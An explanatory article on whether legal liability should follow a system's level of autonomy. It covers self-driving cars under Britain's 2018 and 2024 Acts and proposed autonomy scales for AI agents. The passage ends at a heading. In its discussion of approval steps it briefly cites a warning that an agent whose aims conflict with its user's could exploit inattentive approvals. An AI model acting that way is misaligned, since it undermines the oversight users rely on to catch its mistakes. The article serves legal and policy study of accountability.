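# Liability that follows the level of autonomy, from self-driving cars to AI agents

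## Fault, control and levels of autonomy

Liability law determines who is responsible for harm, and above all who must pay for it. This is harder to decide when a machine was acting by itself. Some proposals base the answer on the machine's level of autonomy, a grade for how far it acts without a person directing or watching it. As the level rises, responsibility shifts from the user to the developer, meaning whoever built the underlying model or the software that lets the system act. Lawmakers and scholars first developed the idea for self-driving cars. Some now want to apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user with limited supervision.

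If such a system injures a bystander while its user is not steering it, it can be hard to decide who should pay. The candidates are the user, the developer and often a deployer, a business that uses the system or offers it to others. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat in the driving seat to take over when necessary. According to Zarra's *The cost of AI-driven accidents*, federal investigators found that she was watching a show on her phone and noticed the victim half a second before the impact. The car's software had detected the victim about six seconds before the impact, but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a car and then as a bicycle. Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking and was relying on the safety driver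 to brake. In September 2020, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

The safety driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, and Uber might have prevented it by leaving automatic emergency braking enabled. Which failure matters more depends on the kind of liability at stake.

### What the law means by liability

Negligence is the default basis for liability. A person who causes reasonably foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care must compensate the victim, who generally has to prove the carelessness. How much care is reasonable (the standard of care) depends on the person's position. Control is central because the defendant is claimed to have been able to prevent the harm and failed to do so. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the think tank Interface that applies the British approach to AI agents, gives the example of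 a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking, so that a customer falls in.

Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. The owner of a dog that bites someone, or the operator of a chemical plant that leaks, pays if the victim can prove the injury and its cause. Control matters less but is still relevant, because the person who pays is usually the one who chose to keep the dangerous thing or run the dangerous activity.

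Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for another's wrong. The usual example is an employer, who is liable if an electrician they employ wires a house badly, because the employer has effective control over how the electrician works. The doctrine applies to AI only by analogy, since a program is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong of its own.

Product liability makes producers pay for harm caused by their defective products. It depends on the producer's past control, specifically whether the defect existed when the product left the manufacturer's hands. This test makes sense for a phone charger that catches fire, but it fits less well for a car or an AI agent whose developer keeps updating its software for years.

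"Control" can mean the power to prevent a particular accident, the choice to run a risk at all, authority over a worker, or custody of a product before sale. Arguments about autonomy tend to shift from one of these meanings to another.

All four kinds of liability concern civil compensation, which is money for the person who was hurt. Criminal liability is between the accused and the state, and it ends in punishment. An authority imposes regulatory sanctions on a company it oversees, in the form of warnings, orders to improve, suspended permits or "civil penalties", which are not compensation despite their name. A lawmaker can change the rules for one of these three without changing the others.

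In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, recommended that the person in the driving seat should be immune from prosecution for the way a vehicle drives itself. They also recommended that a regulator should have power to sanction the company behind the vehicle. They left civil compensation largely to the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which they judged "good enough for now". Goudkamp's *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* explains that, under this Act, the vehicle's insurer is strictly liable to the victim and can then claim the money back from anyone who was responsible for the accident. The victim therefore does not need to find out who was in control. Interface blurs the distinction between criminal and civil liability when it writes that the British user is not "(criminally)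 liable for damages", since compensation for damage is a matter of civil law.

### The SAE levels

Most discussions of automated driving take their terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to which parts of the driving the human does and which the system does.

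Its term "dynamic driving task" means the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating and braking, while watching the surroundings and reacting to them. The task excludes deciding where and when to go, as well as many of drivers' legal duties, such as holding insurance, keeping the car roadworthy and making sure that children wear seat belts. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed a feature. A feature might work only on motorways, in Milton Keynes, in daylight, below 60 km/h, or when it is not snowing.

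In the table below, the fallback is whoever has to respond when the system fails or is about to leave those conditions.

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
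| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | User, on request or after an evident failure | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typically skilled human could drive |

The main change in the division of work between human and car comes between levels 2 and 3, when the human stops watching the road. Levels 4 and 5 divide the work in the same way and differ only in the range of conditions in which the car can drive itself.

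Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One car may have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 valet parking, and its user may use several of these in a single trip. A rule that tied liability to the level would therefore need a reliable record of which feature was on at the time of the crash. The levels also don't rank features by technical difficulty. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

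Level 3 is the hardest case for lawyers. The user may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the system issues a request to intervene. The user must also respond to an evident mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request. This makes the user something between a driver and a passenger. If a level 4 user ignores an alert, the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, for instance on the hard shoulder with hazard lights on. A level 3 feature may be able to do this in some cases, but the definition does not require it, so an inattentive human can be the last safeguard. Zarra doubts that people can do this job well and worries that they will be blamed for accidents they had little control over. In 2018 the British government told Parliament that the new compensation statute did not apply to level 3 vehicles, as Goudkamp notes.

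SAE International did not design its levels to be written into law. In the 2021 edition it described them as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". More importantly, a level reflects what the manufacturer intended. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, and poor performance does not change it. A level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle is still level 5. A user who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still, by definition, the person ready to take over. A test car has the level its maker is aiming for, even if a test driver must supervise it throughout, so a court in Arizona could not have determined from the level alone who was supposed to be watching the road in Tempe.

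If liability followed the SAE level directly, a manufacturer could protect itself by declaring a capable feature to be level 2, which would keep the human responsible. This is a good reason for somebody other than the manufacturer to apply the legal test. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended such a test and did not tie it to any SAE level. They had also found in their consultations that even people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered.

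SAE International's September 2026 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), gives each level a longer plain description to make the levels easier to understand. It describes Level 3, for example, as automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. The roles still depend on design rather than performance, and the new edition includes a statement that it is not a safety standard.

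### From control to responsibility

The case for letting liability follow autonomy has four steps, which are not equally secure.

1. Fault presupposes control. A person is at fault only for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented. (Widely accepted for punishment, disputed as a basis for compensation.)
2. Autonomy takes control away from the user. (Disputed.)
3. The developer shaped the system's behaviour. (Fairly secure for vehicles, disputed for AI agents.)
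4. So responsibility should move from the user to the developer. (Disputed, even by some who accept the first three steps.)

The history of liability for ordinary cars fits poorly with the first step. Britain made third-party motor insurance compulsory in 1930, and Goudkamp describes how courts across the common-law world then raised the standard of care for drivers until it came close to liability without fault. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) the English Court of Appeal held that a learner must drive as well as a reasonably competent motorist, which a learner plainly cannot do. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah called this "stretching" the law and attributed it partly to judges' sympathy for the injured and partly to their knowledge that an insurer would pay. In 1984 the New South Wales Law Reform Commission observed that relatively few defendants would be liable if courts strictly applied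 the standards of ordinary road users. Compensation for road accidents had thus become less dependent on control long before cars could steer themselves, so anyone who wants to change who pays it on grounds of control needs a further reason. This history does not refute the first step as a claim about blame, and it has little bearing on criminal law.

The problem with the second step is that users rarely lose all control. SAE International discourages the word "control" in this context because saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority. Even at level 5, somebody decides to make the trip and somebody switches the system on. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission add that a vehicle with nobody in the driving seat may still rely on human assistants in a remote operations centre. Similarly, the user of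 an AI agent chooses which agent to use and what to ask of it. Interface favours moving liability towards developers, but it concedes that users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to be "off the hook", and it wants neither side to escape liability entirely.

As for the third step, a car's manufacturer at least decides what the driving system is for and where it may operate. With an AI agent, one firm may have trained the base model, another adapted it and a third written the software connecting it to a browser or a bank account. The agent may also pass work to other agents. Interface treats all these firms as "the developer" and suggests that an effective regime will often hold them jointly responsible. Joint responsibility helps victims, who could hardly be expected to work out which firm did what, but it does not show that each firm shaped the behaviour that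 caused the harm.

The fourth step has a gap. A developer can shape a system's behaviour without being able to foresee what it will do, and Interface expects that many harms from AI agents will be hard to foresee. If neither the user nor the developer could have foreseen the harm, neither is liable under the first step, and the victim goes without compensation. Making the developer pay anyway requires strict liability, or a product rule based on defects rather than care. That needs a different justification, perhaps that the developer can make the next version safer or insure against the loss. These may well be good reasons, but they would also apply to some systems with very little autonomy.

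"Responsibility" in the conclusion could also mean punishment, sanctions or compensation, and the argument is much stronger for punishment than for compensation. It seems wrong to convict someone of careless driving when the law did not require them to watch the road. Whether that person, or their insurer, should contribute to the victim's medical bills is a separate question.

There are three positions on whether liability should depend on a system's level of autonomy. The first sets a single threshold. Once a system passes a legal test, the person using it is no longer responsible for how it performs the task, as under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The second, which Interface proposes for AI agents, is a sliding scale on which responsibility shifts gradually towards the developer as the level of autonomy rises. The third is that the rules about who pays should not depend on autonomy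 at all.

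## One legal threshold: Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain has chosen a single threshold. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (the Law Commissions) argued for one clear line in law because "humans either pay attention or they do not". They accepted that the technology improves gradually and that a very good assistance feature may look much like one that drives the car by itself. But if the law allows the person in the driving seat to look away, it can't then hold them accountable for failing to notice a hazard. The Law Commissions also wanted manufacturers to gain a commercial advantage from building cars that are safe without human monitoring.

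They did not use an SAE level as the threshold, because they wanted a regulator to verify what the vehicle can do, whatever its maker intended. They also found the boundary between levels 3 and 4 too unclear to use as a legal test. The ability to come to a safe stop does not reliably separate the two levels, though people often assume it does, because a stop in the current traffic lane may count and some level 3 features can manage that too.

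The test the Law Commissions recommended is stricter than level 3, because it does not rely on the user to respond to evident failures without an alert. They thought this was too much to expect of someone busy with something else, since even attentive drivers often handle burst tyres badly. They had the same doubts about German law, which expects users to take over when "obvious circumstances" call for it, and French law, which expects them to make way for emergency vehicles. A user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. The Law Commissions feared that such duties would be based on the software's limits rather than on what a distracted person could do, and that users would be blamed for the software's failures. But their test is looser than level 4, because a car can pass even if its safety depends partly on a person taking over after a clear and timely alert.

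### The self-driving test and authorisation

Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) contains the self-driving test. A vehicle passes if its maker intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if the feature can in fact do so safely and legally. The terms have specific meanings:

- "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle's motion, and that no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A remote employee who watches through a camera, ready to brake, would count as monitoring it.
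- "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard.
- "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

A feature might pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for city streets, since the test applies to particular places and circumstances.

When the Law Commissions consulted on how safe automated vehicles should be, no answer won a majority. Of 89 respondents, 22 wanted the vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful driver. Another 24 preferred the lower standard of being safer than the average driver, an average that includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. The Law Commissions concluded that this was a political judgement and left it to ministers. The UK Parliament then narrowed the ministers' choice by requiring them to write a statement of safety principles that aims for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers,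 and for safer roads overall.

The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle passes. Each authorisation must identify the self-driving feature, where it may operate, how it is switched on and off, and whether it needs a user-in-charge (a person in a position to control the vehicle who is not controlling it). The authorisation gives courts an official record of what counts as self-driving for that vehicle, which an SAE level could not.

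Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. This may be the manufacturer or the software developer. It needs a good reputation, enough money and the competence to keep the vehicle up to the test's standard while it is authorised. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the minister can also require a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems. The Law Commissions expected operators to do this mostly from remote centres, where staff would answer alerts from the vehicles without driving them. One company could hold both roles.

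### The user's immunity from prosecution

Under section 47 of the 2024 Act, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. This protection also covers the moments after a person takes over, if the offence results from something the vehicle did and the person drives as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The Law Commissions had given the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes the wheel. They first proposed a defence only for offences that a competent driver could not have avoided, but widened it after consultees objected that people need time to re-engage with driving.

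Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The vehicle has issued a transition demand, telling the user to take over within a set period, and that period has ended.
- The offence arises from where the vehicle has stopped or parked, and the user has chosen to leave it there.
- The vehicle has entered or stayed in a toll or charging area without payment.
- The feature is running outside its authorised places or circumstances because the user deliberately interfered with the equipment, or knew that someone else had.

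Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for all other purposes, so they keep the duties outside the dynamic driving task, such as insurance and seat belts. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so prosecutors could still charge a user who was drunk or had no licence.

Under section 51, anyone who relies on the immunity in a criminal case must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired. This will usually require data from the vehicle. The Law Commissions recommended recording the time and place of every activation, transition demand and detected collision, and keeping the records for 39 months, though they had insurance claims in mind. The rule is understandable, because a driver who had never switched the feature on would have a reason to say that they had. But it leaves an innocent user dependent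 on records that the company is likely to hold.

### What the company faces

If an authorised vehicle does something that would be an offence with a human in control, no one is prosecuted in the driver's place. Under the Act, it is a "traffic infraction", and the minister can order the authorised self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions (a compliance notice), order it to put right the harm to other road users (a redress notice) or impose a monetary penalty. The minister can also change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. If the licensed operator's failings were the sole cause of the infraction, the authorised self-driving entity cannot be given a notice or a penalty.

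The Law Commissions used speeding to show how this would work. A camera records a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone, and the police write to its registered keeper, who produces data showing that the car was driving itself. The police then pass the case to the regulator, which asks the company what went wrong. The company does not automatically get the fixed fine a driver would, because the purpose is to correct the software. A single correction could stop every car of that type from speeding on that road.

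The company and its managers can still be prosecuted for what they tell the regulator, though not for how the car drives. Giving false safety information, or withholding required information, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consented to the underlying offence are also guilty of it. A company that discloses everything commits neither offence, even if it releases software that kills someone.

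Redress notices can serve as both sanctions and compensation. The minister can use one to make a company pay a road user, who can then recover the money as a debt. Most compensation, however, comes under a different statute.

### Who pays the victim

Section 2 of the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer strictly liable for death, injury and most property damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The person in the driving seat can also claim. Goudkamp points out that in a conventional car, the driver is the only person who does not benefit from the cover they have bought.

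Careless users can lose this protection. A person in charge who negligently lets the vehicle start driving itself when it is not appropriate, for instance in weather the feature cannot handle, gets nothing if that was the whole cause of the accident. An insurer may also refuse to pay an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. An injured pedestrian still gets paid in all these cases. In the software cases, the insurer can then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows.

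Section 5 lets the insurer recover the money from others, but it does not make the manufacturer liable for anything new, so the insurer still has to prove negligence or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That Act implements a European directive of 1985, which was written without software in mind. The Law Commissions said it is uncertain how far the Act covers updates sent over the air. If an algorithm is opaque, it may also be hard to prove that it was defective or that it caused the crash. Producers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and claims expire ten years after the product went into circulation. The Law Commissions recommended a review of product liability as a whole, but did not think it essential for automated vehicles, because victims would claim from insurers, who could often settle with manufacturers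 out of court.

Goudkamp expects insurers to bring most of their recovery claims against the drivers of other vehicles, since a British insurer would then pay. He adds that British premium payers may bear the cost of crashes for which an overseas company was responsible. Britain has moved responsibility for how the car drives from the user to the company, but whether the cost of accidents moves too will depend on how often insurers recover from manufacturers.

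In 2019 Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, proposed making manufacturers pay for injuries without proof of a defect. As under the British scheme, victims would not have to prove fault. But when nobody can show what went wrong with the software, the British scheme leaves the cost with the insurer, and through it the people who buy motor insurance, while Abraham and Rabin would leave it with the manufacturer, who can change the software. British insurers could put some of the same pressure on manufacturers to improve their software by charging more to cover models with poor records, but only if they have enough data to tell the models apart.

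### Criticisms of the 2018 Act

Goudkamp objects that the threshold excludes people with an equally good claim. He imagines a partly automated car that hits a pedestrian because of a defect in its technology. The driver was monitoring the car, as the law required, but had no time to react. The pedestrian has no claim under the 2018 Act, because the car needed monitoring, and none against the driver, who was not at fault. The pedestrian can only sue the manufacturer, with all the difficulties of product liability. The insurer would have paid if the same defect had appeared in a car that was legally driving itself.

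He also asks why a pedestrian's right to compensation should depend on the kind of vehicle that hits them. Victims of conventional cars must usually prove fault, although courts make this fairly easy. The disparity will matter less as automated vehicles spread, but he expects that to take decades.

Goudkamp also criticises the drafting. He calls the complexity of the rules for victims who were partly to blame "nothing short of an embarrassment". A court must reduce such a victim's compensation as though the victim had sued "a person other than the insurer or vehicle owner", but the Act does not identify this person, who may not exist. Goudkamp suggests that the phrase might mean an imaginary human who drove just as the vehicle did.

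The Law Commissions had already looked at the rules on shared blame and causation, and concluded that on these two issues the Act was "good enough for now". They thought it unhelpful to speculate about crashes that had not happened yet, and 38 of the 58 consultees who answered agreed that a review should wait for practical experience. Waiting is a reasonable response to complaints about drafting, because courts can settle what unclear words mean. It does not help Goudkamp's pedestrian, because the wording that excludes cars in need of monitoring is quite clear and only Parliament could change it.

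He and the Law Commissions saw a gap in compensation for victims of uninsured automated vehicles. For ordinary cars, an industry body called the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims when the driver has no insurance, but its agreements did not cover vehicles driving themselves. The Law Commissions wanted the government to fix this before authorising any vehicle.

### A motorway crash, in two versions

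Suppose that both Acts are fully in force and a car has an authorised motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge. In the first version, the feature is on and the user is reading email on the car's built-in screen. The car fails to slow down and runs into the back of a van, injuring the van's driver.

In the second version, the car approaches roadworks it cannot handle and issues a transition demand, which the user ignores. When the transition period ends, the car stops in its lane with its hazard lights flashing, and the van runs into the back of it, again injuring the van's driver.

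| | In self-driving mode | After the expired transition demand |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces prosecution for the driving | Nobody in the car | The user, perhaps for careless driving or for stopping unnecessarily on a motorway |
| Who faces regulatory sanctions | The authorised self-driving entity | Possibly the authorised self-driving entity as well |
| Who pays the van's driver | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | Probably the car's insurer, less a reduction if the van's driver was careless |
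| Who may have to reimburse the insurer | The manufacturer, if the insurer proves negligence or a defect | The same, though the user's inaction complicates the claim |

The first version is fairly clear, but the second is not. Under section 48(2), the user regains the immunity if the offence results from the vehicle breaching the requirement to deal safely with a missed takeover. The user need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. The Law Commissions expected that dealing safely would mean at least a controlled stop in lane with hazard lights, and thought that the user could be guilty of an offence because of such a stop. Whether the user is immune depends on technical authorisation requirements that they have probably never read. The user can be prosecuted if the requirements accept the stop, but if they require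 this car to reach the hard shoulder, the stop is a breach and the user is immune.

It is also uncertain how much of the car's behaviour counts as the user's. The Law Commissions wanted the user to answer for anything the vehicle did after the transition period. The UK Parliament was more cautious. Under section 49 the user counts as the driver, but the vehicle's behaviour does not count as brought about by the user "when it is not in fact so brought about". Ignoring an alarm looks like careless driving on any reading. It is less clear whether a user who sat still while the software stopped the car on a motorway has themselves "stopped" there.

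For compensation, the difficult question is whether the car was still "driving itself", which the 2018 Act defines as operating in a mode in which no individual controls the vehicle or needs to monitor it. Once the user should have taken over, one could argue either way, and Goudkamp singles out the handover as a likely source of disputes. The answer may matter little to the van's driver, because the same policy must cover both the person in charge and the car, and someone who ignored an alarm was probably negligent anyway. The van's driver must still show that the stationary car caused the collision, and the Law Commissions found disagreement about when an automated vehicle that stops unexpectedly has "caused" a crash behind it.

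Whether the car was driving itself matters more to an injured user. If it was, they can claim from the insurer. The exclusion for negligent users covers only negligence in letting the car start to drive itself, so ignoring the alarm to take back control would reduce their compensation but not necessarily end it. If the car was no longer driving itself, they have no claim under the 2018 Act.

### What is in force in late 2026

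As of 12 June 2026, most of this was not yet in force, including the self-driving test, the authorisation scheme, the sanctions and the user's immunity. Parliament also barred the minister from authorising any vehicle until both Houses have approved the statement of safety principles. In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

The insurer's liability under the 2018 Act has been in force since 21 April 2021. It applies only to vehicles on a list kept by the minister, regardless of how well an unlisted vehicle drives. The Law Commissions recommended replacing the list with authorisation, but the 2024 Act's related amendments were also not in force in June 2026.

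Passenger services may arrive sooner. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), several companies have been testing driverless vehicles in the city and hope to launch services before the end of 2026, which could make London the first European city to have them. The government grants the permits, but the city's transport authority, Transport for London, must consent, and in October it had not said when it would publish its guidance. A vehicle with nobody in the driving seat has no user-in-charge to prosecute or protect. Whether the 2018 Act covers the vehicle will matter more to an injured pedestrian, who would otherwise have to prove negligence or a defect.

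## A sliding scale for AI agents

A person in a driving seat either watches the road or does not, but the user of an AI agent has more options, such as approving every click, approving a plan, setting a spending limit or waiting for the result. Interface proposes five autonomy levels for agents, with liability moving gradually from the user to the developer as the level rises. It published the proposal in April 2025 with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Soder, Smakman and colleagues presented an earlier version in *Levels of Autonomy* (2024), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Interface's proposal is mainly about civil compensation, though Interface suggests regulators could also use the levels to decide which systems their rules should cover.

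### The five levels

An agent's level depends on three things:

- Scope: does it handle narrow, predefined tasks or broad, open-ended goals?
- Control: does the user or the system decide when the agent acts and how it completes the task?
- Access: does it work in a closed system, in a limited set of domains, or in an open environment such as the whole web?

| Level | The agent | Who is liable | Does strict liability fit? |
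|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Handles a few narrow tasks under substantial oversight | Largely the user | Unlikely |
| 3 | Still has a limited range of actions | Unclear (see below) | Unlikely |
| 4 | Pursues broad goals, with checks such as restricted domains, approval of plans and sign-off for transactions | Shifting towards the developer | Only if the checks leave too much risk |
| 5 | Pursues broad goals with very open access and few chances for human oversight | The developer bears a greater share | Possibly |

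Interface gives two answers for level 3. In its summary, responsibility begins to move to developers at levels 3 and 4. In the main text, it stays with the user up to level 3, because users at those levels are more clearly "in charge" of what the agent does. Neither version specifies each party's share, so the difference may be one of emphasis. But a business using a level 3 agent would want to know whether it would share the cost of an accident with the developer or bear it alone.

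### What the levels are for

The scale's main use is to help courts set the standard of care, because an agent's level indicates what the defendant was able to do. The user of a low-level agent can choose where it works, word the instructions carefully, watch its safeguards and step in. The user of a level 5 agent can do little after giving the instructions. In *Position*, a companion paper by largely the same group, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue that technical research on AI systems can help identify which harms were foreseeable.

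The levels might also show where strict liability fits. The law usually reserves it for activities that remain dangerous even when everyone takes care, and Interface thinks level 5 agents might qualify because their access is open-ended. This part of the proposal is weaker, because an open-ended agent isn't necessarily dangerous. A narrow agent that sets the dose on a hospital pump could kill someone, while an open-ended one that searches the web for holiday ideas is unlikely to injure anyone.

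The last use is to reward developers for keeping users in control. If level 5 agents carried more liability, developers would have a reason to build level 3 or 4 agents instead, with approval steps for payments, records of decisions and emergency overrides. But they might add approval steps that nobody reads. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) warn in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that disengaged users approve actions less carefully, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this. Interface advises developers to consider how a "reasonable average person" would interact with the system. If courts applied the same test, an approval step would reduce the developer's liability only when an ordinary user could have caught the mistake.

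### How far British law supports the scale

Interface presents its scale as a lesson from British law, but the two Acts support it less than Interface suggests. Each Act draws a single line, though Interface writes that both classify vehicles by levels of autonomy. The Law Commissions deliberately kept the SAE levels out of the test they recommended. Under the 2024 Act, the user-in-charge is the person who is not controlling the vehicle, and is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. Interface writes instead that users are liable under that Act when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, and reasons that users of level 1 to 3 agents are in a similar position.

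Under the 2024 Act, the company behind the vehicle faces notices and penalties from a regulator, but prosecutors cannot charge it for the driving. Interface's box on the two Acts instead describes the 2024 Act as assigning criminal responsibility to the company.

A bigger difficulty is that the scale is about who compensates the victim, while the 2024 Act is mostly about punishment and sanctions. The 2018 Act, which covers most compensation, gives manufacturers no new liability, so Britain has not moved the cost of accidents to developers, either gradually or all at once. Interface separately suggests special insurance for AI agents, which is closer to British law. The insurer would pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Such a scheme could pay victims without anyone working out the agent's level of autonomy.

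A scale could still be a good idea for agents, and negligence law is a better argument for it than the British precedent. Criminal law needs a clear line because people must know in advance whether they may look away, but negligence already works by degrees, since courts ask how much care was reasonable in the circumstances.

### One purchase, three kinds of approval

Suppose a man asks an AI purchasing agent to buy an electric heater for his elderly neighbour and have it delivered to her flat. The agent orders a cheap model that the manufacturer has recalled for overheating, which the seller's page mentions near the bottom. The heater starts a fire and injures the neighbour. She might sue the manufacturer or the seller, but this example concerns how the scale would divide liability between the user and the agent's developer.

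If the agent asks for approval at every step, the man sees the seller's page before the order goes through. He is in charge, and a court might well find that a careful buyer would have read the page. The answer changes if the agent shows him only a picture and a price, because the developer decided what the approval screen would contain and left out the one fact he needed.

Now suppose that he approves only a plan to find a well-reviewed heater under £50, buy it, and have it delivered by Friday. Nothing is wrong with the plan. He could have told the agent to check for recalls, but few buyers would think of that, and the developer could have built the check into every purchase. Interface lists approval of plans among the checks on a level 4 agent, so liability would shift towards the developer.

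In the last version he has told the agent to look after his neighbour's shopping, and when the weather turns cold it buys the heater without asking. This looks like level 5. The developer would bear more of the liability, perhaps even without proof of carelessness. But the man chose this agent and gave it his bank card. A court would consider whether he had any reason to trust it with electrical goods, and whether he could have set it to ask first.

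The developer could have built the same recall check into all three versions at about the same cost. The versions differ in how much the user could have done, so the level of autonomy is a better guide to the user's duty than to the developer's.

### Keeping users careful

Interface acknowledges that the comparison with cars has limits. Cars pose an obvious risk to life but operate in a fairly limited domain, and in April 2025 there was little evidence on whether the British scheme worked. More importantly, a regulator must authorise a self-driving car before the scheme applies to it, and no comparable scheme exists for agents. Users have no official assurance that an agent is safe, so they need to take more care in choosing one, and developers need to give them clear information about what the agent can do and how safe it is.

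Interface uses the same reasoning to address the risk that users shielded from liability become careless. It would leave "neither party fully off the hook". Users would still be responsible for how they choose and oversee an agent. Developers would be responsible for their safety practices, for giving users enough chances to intervene, and for safeguards where human oversight falls short.

This reply is sensible, but it changes the proposal. As autonomy rises, the user's duty shifts from supervising the agent to deciding whether to use it at all, rather than simply shrinking. That decision needs more care when nobody will be able to step in later. Someone who hands a bank card to an untested level 5 agent may be more careless than someone who skims an approval screen. Official authorisation would relieve users of part of this duty, and Interface asks whether level 5 agents should need it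 in high-risk or open-ended settings.

### Can anyone assign the levels?

Liability can follow an agent's level of autonomy only if somebody can determine that level. Interface calls this a key challenge, and researchers have not agreed on what to measure. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes four rival scales. One is based on how many tasks the agent can do without oversight, another on the agent's role, and a third on the user's role. The fourth, from the OECD, is based on whether a human must approve an action, can stop it, or has no part in it.

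Feng and colleagues devised the scale of user roles. They define autonomy as how far the developer designed the agent to work without its user. This is separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They illustrate the levels with a single agent and a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

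| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user does the research | Direct the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for the user's views | Comment, request changes and pause the work |
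| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it needs a password or approval, for instance of the report's format | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the full report alone | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

The same agent can have different levels on this scale and Interface's. For Feng and colleagues, users review the plan at levels 2 and 3, while a level 4 agent shows its plan only for information. Interface treats approval of a plan as a level 4 check. The agent that bought the heater under an approved plan could therefore be at level 3 for Feng and colleagues and level 4 for Interface. Interface's main text leaves liability with the user up to level 3, so a court that applied Interface's liability rule to Feng and colleagues' levels could make the wrong person pay.

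Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool or moving the agent to a new environment. To find the level, testers would first run the agent without a user, then gradually add human help until its success rate passed a set threshold.

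Like British authorisation, this would take the final decision away from the developer. But the certificate would not show that the agent was safe, and the test could give a misleading result. An agent that never consults its user and often fails would not count as level 5, even though its user could not have prevented the failures.

Inspecting an agent's code is cheaper than running the agent and avoids the damage it might do. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers gave each application a low, middle or high score on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it can reach, how its parts interact, when it consults a human, and how well people can monitor it. Some of this is easy to find in the code. For example, one AutoGen setting determines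 whether an agent always or never waits for human input. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for working without human input, and eight got it for the actions they could take.

The researchers' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a measure where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more about when the application consults a human (0.65) than about what actions it can take (0.30). The low agreement about actions is a problem for Interface, whose scale depends partly on the agent's scope and access. Experts for opposing sides in a lawsuit would probably agree even less.

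Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses how the agent and its user interact. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that one part of a system may consult the user while many others work unseen. They also leave open whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks before each mouse click.

Code inspection may be more useful for working out which developer was responsible. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, but one consistently ran code outside the framework's default protected environment. If that had caused harm, a court could have seen which firm made the choice. That would help divide the damages among the firms that Interface groups together as "the developer".

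### Autonomy that changes during a task

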